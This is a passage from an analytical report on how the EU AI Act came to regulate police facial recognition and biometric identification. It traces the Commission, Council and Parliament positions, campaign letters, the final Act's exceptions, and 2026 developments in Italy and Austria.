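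Parliament went the other way. Its committees agreed on a compromise in May 2023, and the full house adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. By then the three institutions stood far apart:

| Use in publicly accessible spaces | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | banned, with three exceptions | banned, with wider exceptions | banned |
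| Live identification by private operators | allowed as high-risk | allowed as high-risk, but under the police rules when acting for police | banned |
| Identification from recorded footage | allowed as high-risk | allowed as high-risk | banned, except for police investigating serious crimes with a judge's approval |

Parliament also voted to ban biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, the bulk collection of online photographs for facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education.

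The rule on recorded footage was the main concession to the police. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, describes it as the only exception to a general ban on identifying people from such footage. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas add that the search had to be targeted and connected to a serious crime already committed, such as terrorism, human trafficking or money laundering. EDRi was disappointed because it considers retrospective identification as harmful as live identification.

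According to Agence Europe, the EPP had obtained this concession after the committees rejected its attempt to permit live identification. It then surprised the other groups by trying again in the full Parliament. Parliament rejected its amendment, which would have let police use live identification to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Members also voted 327 to 233 against an introductory passage to the effect that in extraordinary circumstances the benefits, particularly for children's safety, could outweigh the risks.

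Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, report a vote of 335 to 235 for the ban itself. That margin of 100 is slightly above the range of 38 to 94 that EDRi gives for the separate votes on biometrics. By either account, the ban had a secure majority but much less support than the Act as a whole.

### The case for exceptions

Supporters of the exceptions said the Commission had already found a reasonable balance. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas make the case in most detail. They argue that a complete ban would stop police from using the technology, even under the strictest conditions, to find a missing child or prevent an attack. They also ask why the Commission trusted private companies more than the police, since its draft restricted live identification only for law enforcement. And they worry that a suspect could escape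 while officers wait for a judge to approve a search of recorded footage.

Parliament's position answers the point about private companies by banning their live identification systems too. The worry about delay is a reasonable argument for an emergency procedure. The Commission's draft already had one for live identification, and Parliament could have added one to its rule on recorded footage while still requiring a judge's approval.

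The search for a missing child is the hardest case for supporters of a ban. The regulators warned that there will always be enough suspects to keep the cameras on, but this applies less to a search that has one target and ends when police find the child. The warning applies much better to the arrest warrant exception, because a large city probably always contains somebody wanted for a crime on the list. Parliament could have kept the exception that covers missing children and deleted the one for arrest warrants, but the EPP's amendment offered all three exceptions together.

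Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, replied that police could still identify people from recordings after a serious crime. The EPP was worried about stopping attacks, and this would only help to catch the attacker afterwards.

### How much the global letter contributed

Parliament ended up close to what the global letter had asked for on live cameras. The letter certainly reached the EU debate, but it is much harder to show that it changed anyone's mind. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Europe's AI Rules Open Door To Mass Use of Facial Recognition* shows that Politico covered the letter within a day and presented it as part of a backlash against the Commission's proposal. The May 2022 letter then put the global letter directly before members of Parliament.

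The October 2021 resolution does not cite the letter, but this is only weak evidence that the letter had little influence, because the resolution's opening list of sources contains only treaties, laws and official documents. EDRi's omission is stronger evidence, because EDRi helped to write the letter and had good reason to publicise any success. *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*, which EDRi published five weeks after the launch, mentions the data protection authorities, a parliamentary committee and the 116 members, but not the global call. In its account of the June 2023 vote, EDRi credited the result to the organisations and people behind Reclaim Your Face.

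Similar wording does not show that the letter influenced the October resolution either. Both call for an end to public funding for some biometric surveillance and for police to be stopped from using private facial recognition databases. But the resolution links the second demand to Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet, and to an earlier opinion of the EDPB. According to ECNL, more than 40 organisations had also lobbied on the resolution itself.

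The joint opinion of the data protection authorities probably carried more weight, because it came from official bodies and examined the Commission's draft in detail. By September 2021 Brando Benifei, who later steered the Act through Parliament with Tudorache, was calling for a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible areas. Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn't go far enough* notes that the authorities had reached the same conclusion in June. That does not prove they persuaded Benifei, whose stated reasons were errors, hacking and abuse by governments and businesses.

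The campaigns also overlapped too much to separate their effects completely. EDRi coordinated Reclaim Your Face, co-wrote the global letter and signed the May 2022 letter, so a member of Parliament who listened to EDRi was hearing from all three campaigns. The global letter could add evidence of support from outside Europe, which EDRi had hoped would make a ban look more realistic. But before that letter existed, 116 members had asked for limits and 40 for a ban.

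## The final EU rule and its use, mid-2023 to December 2026

After the June 2023 vote, Parliament and the Council had to reconcile their opposing positions on the AI Act. They reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. The governments kept their exceptions for live identification by police, but in a narrower form.

### The September call and the December deal

During the talks, EDRi and Big Brother Watch coordinated a second global appeal. It asked police, other authorities and private companies to immediately stop using facial recognition for surveillance of publicly accessible spaces and of people in migration or asylum contexts. Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance* mentions more than 110 organisations. The *Global statement* published by epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, lists 120 organisations and 60 individual experts.

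The 2023 statement was much easier to sign than the 2021 letter. It covers only facial recognition, and its argument is two sentences long. Its reasons include incompatibility with human rights, missing safeguards and the lack of a democratic mandate, so someone who thought a good law might one day make the technology acceptable could sign it. That view is incompatible with the 2021 letter.

The signatories also differed from those of the 2021 letter. The United Kingdom had 27 organisations, the United States 12, Germany 10 and India one. Brazil, which had the most signatories in 2021, had none. Of the six groups that drafted the 2021 letter, Access Now, EDRi and Human Rights Watch signed, and Amnesty took part through its British section. The Indian and Brazilian drafters did not sign. The statement does not mention the AI Act, so it put at most indirect pressure on the negotiators.

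In the December deal, governments won permission for police to use live identification in three situations. They also avoided a ban on private operators and a general ban on searching recorded footage. The Act does not apply to national security. Parliament got a shorter list of crimes, a higher sentence threshold and new duties for police before each use. It also won bans on some scraping, categorisation and emotion recognition, but had to drop its proposed ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards.

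Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act entered into force that August, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

### When police may identify people live

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

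- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

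Annex II has 16 entries, half as many as the European Arrest Warrant list in the Commission's proposal. They include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and "environmental crime". The last of these may still cover the smuggler of exotic plants in EDRi's example.

The exceptions apply only if a country passes a law that permits some or all of them, and that law may be stricter than the Act. Without such a law, the country's police may not identify people live at all. The European Commission confirmed this in its non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025.

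Where a national law exists, police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They also need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they may start without permission, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete everything. The permission must limit the time, the area and the people sought. Police must report each use to the data protection authority, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based on a match alone.

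The Act allows live use only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". This rules out general searches for anyone of interest, but it does not rule out scanning every passer-by, which the letter opposed.

### Recorded footage and the related bans

Article 26(10), part of the article on the duties of those who use high-risk systems, sets the rules for post identification. Police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person need permission from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption covers perhaps the most common search, in which a detective tries to identify an unknown offender from a picture.

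The article has no list of crimes and no minimum sentence, but it forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person.

Much therefore depends on how long a delay can be before identification is no longer "live". The Act counts short delays as live so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few seconds. Under the Commission's guidelines, identification generally stops being live once the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them. This test is more useful than the Commission's original wording, which the data protection authorities had criticised as unclear, but the same delay could count as live in a stadium and as post identification in a station.

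Three other prohibitions in Article 5 concern biometrics. The Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. It bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans biometric categorisation to deduce someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Inferring age or gender remains legal, as does reading emotions at a border or in a shop, subject to other law.

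A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the ban on live identification or its exceptions. It added a ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, which has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as biometric identification from August 2026 to December 2027. These duties include Article 26(10), the Act's rule on permission for searching recordings. Until it applies, such searches depend on national law and the EU's 2016 directive on police data.

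### One suspect at a railway station

Suppose police know a suspect's name, have a photograph, and want to use the cameras at a railway station to find the person.

Police may run a live biometric search for a terrorism suspect at a station if their country has passed the necessary law. They must also complete the required assessment, register the system and obtain permission for that suspect, that station and a limited period.

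Police may not run a live biometric search over an ordinary theft, even if national law punishes theft with more than four years in prison. Annex II includes armed robbery but not ordinary theft, and no judge can add theft to the list.

The distinction mostly disappears for recorded footage. Once Article 26(10) applies, police may search the station's recordings for the terrorist or the thief under the same procedure. They need permission in both cases because they already know whom they are looking for, and the search must be strictly necessary for the investigation. The Act does not require a judge to refuse a search for someone who stole a bicycle, though a judge might well think it disproportionate to process thousands of faces for that purpose.

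So police who may not look for the thief live at noon could search the recording that evening. The live ban is a real restriction on catching someone on the spot, but it makes little difference to learning where someone has been.

### How the Act compares with the letter

The Act does not fully meet any of the letter's main demands:

| Demand in the 2021 letter | Result | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
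| No live identification by police in public spaces | partly met | bans it, with three exceptions that each country may adopt |
| No identification from recordings | partly met | bans untargeted police searches; allows targeted ones for any offence |
| No private use that could enable mass or discriminatory surveillance | not met | treats private identification as high-risk; data protection law still applies |
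| No surveillance by intelligence agencies | not met | does not cover national security |
| No inference of emotions, gender and similar traits | partly met | bans it for some traits and, for emotions, in some settings |
| Deletion of illegitimately acquired data and models built on it | partly met | bans untargeted scraping for face databases, but sets no general duty to delete |
| No use of matches as evidence | not met | only forbids harmful decisions based solely on a match |
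| Reparation for people harmed | not met | lets people complain to a regulator, but gives no right to compensation |

The Act also falls short of the September 2023 call on migration. Its definition of publicly accessible spaces excludes border control areas, so the ban on live biometric identification does not apply there.

The campaigners criticised the result. Amnesty called the decision not to impose a full ban a "devastating global precedent" and complained that lawmakers had also failed to stop exports of harmful AI. Access Now described the final Act as a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement, and said its prohibitions were full of loopholes. EDRi was also disappointed but soon published a guide to fighting biometric mass surveillance under the new law. Each country has to decide whether to permit live identification, so campaigners could still win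 complete bans on police use country by country, through national parliaments.

When Parliament announced the final vote, it presented the same provisions as a success, saying that police use was prohibited in principle and that the exceptions were exhaustively listed and narrowly defined. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, credited Parliament with getting unacceptable practices banned. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member, said the negotiators had prevented biometric mass surveillance but acknowledged that they could not overcome the governments' resistance to a complete ban.

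Both sides describe the text accurately, but they disagree about whether governments will keep to the narrow exceptions or use them to justify wider surveillance. Italy is the best test of this so far.

### Italy

In March 2026 biometric identification could still be used in Italy only on recorded footage, as Hermes Center (2026) explained on behalf of a coalition that includes Amnesty's Italian section. On 10 June the cabinet gave preliminary approval to a decree on AI in policing. Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026) reports that interior minister Matteo Piantedosi promised the decree would not create a Big Brother and that AI would support police without replacing human decisions.

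The draft, which the lower house of parliament published as Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), had separate rules for three uses:

- **Live, for prevention.** Police could look for missing people and certain victims, or try to prevent an attack or another imminent threat, with a prosecutor's permission for up to 15 days at a time.
- **Live, in criminal cases.** Police could look for suspects and fugitives in Annex II crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A prosecutor had to ask a judge, who could also allow up to 15 days at a time.
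- **After a crime.** Police could search for suspects among the people who had entered a venue or event with public order needs.

The rule on searches after a crime covered everyone who came in, including people who had done nothing. Cameras would record their facial data, and a local database under police control would hold it for seven days, along with their names and any seat numbers from the tickets. Police could search the database only after an offence. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, objected to such databases of all participants in public events, and to exceptions and weak controls that could make the European safeguards ineffective. One submission to Camera dei Deputati (2026) asked parliament to demand that the government delete the whole article.

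The draft did not require a judge's permission for these searches. A police officer would be responsible for them, and the draft's wording resembles the Act's exemption for the initial identification of a suspect. The draft also required enough delay for the search not to count as live. That could be difficult at a football match, where someone who threw a flare 20 minutes ago is probably still in the stand. By the Commission's test, a search for that person would be live. Throwing a flare is not in itself an Annex II crime.

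In late July a parliamentary vote on the draft stalled. On 31 July the European Commission warned that using AI to control citizens would breach the AI Act, according to Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The governing parties were also arguing among themselves. The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). The changes mainly concerned the collection of biometric data in public places, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

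SIAP (2026), a police union, lists minimum requirements for the databases that police search after a crime, duties to delete data, and a guarantee that nothing can be added to the biometric data. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, also reports a stronger role for the privacy authority but finds the basic design unchanged. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), in il Giornale, presents deletion after seven days as one of the new guarantees, although the June draft already contained it.

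Italy's decree allows live identification as well as searches after a crime, though some accounts give the impression that it allows only the searches. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) identifies the final text as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September, and explains that police may identify people live in the permitted cases with authorisation from the judicial authority. Studio Cataldi's *IA* confirms that this includes locating suspects and fugitives, and shows that the final decree kept the link between faces and ticket data at certain venues.

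The sources differ on who has to approve preventive searches. il Giornale and Vinciguerra describe a double check by a prosecutor and a judge, whereas Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale salta l’autorizzazione del magistrato* (2026) says requests for live use go to the prosecutor. Both accounts could be right if the final decree kept the draft's division between criminal cases and prevention. The term "judicial authority" does not settle the question, because in Italy it includes prosecutors.

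A prosecutor's approval might not be enough under EU law. In a 2021 case from Estonia, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the case is not neutral enough to authorise police access to phone data. Italian prosecutors are independent of the government, and the Estonian case concerned a different law, but a defence lawyer could make the same argument about live facial recognition.

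On 1 October, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described the change as a deployment. The legal permission had begun the day before, but cameras may not yet have been matching faces, since the June draft left technical requirements for accuracy, bias checks and security to a later ministerial decree.

The Italian case partly supports each side. The Commission objected before the decree was final, and the government then added safeguards. But Italy went from using only recorded footage to permitting live searches under all three of the Act's exceptions, which is what campaigners had feared.

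### Austria

In Austria, the strongest check on police came from older law. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* (epicenter.works, 2026) describes a man whom police photographed at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023. The police later compared the picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces, found a match and opened a criminal investigation, which ended without a finding of wrongdoing. The man learned about the search only because he asked what data the police held on him.

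epicenter.works filed a complaint for him, and the authority ruled the search unlawful. The police had relied on a general provision for comparing identification data, which lawmakers had written with fingerprints in mind. It did not mention facial recognition. Under the 2016 directive on police data, such sensitive processing needs a clear and precise legal basis, with safeguards in the law itself. The police pointed to their internal rules, and the authority found these insufficient.

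epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 that relied only on this provision was unlawful. It is an interested party, but the conclusion follows if the authority's reasoning is right, because the defect was in the law and not in how police handled one photograph.

The account gives no sign that the software made a mistake, since the man was at the protest. The letter's drafters thought better accuracy would make this kind of harm worse. epicenter.works also mentions an Austrian who was wrongly identified by software as the leader of a criminal organisation and spent two months in prison.

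The ruling is not a ban. Austria's parliament could pass a clear law with proper safeguards, and police could then resume such searches.
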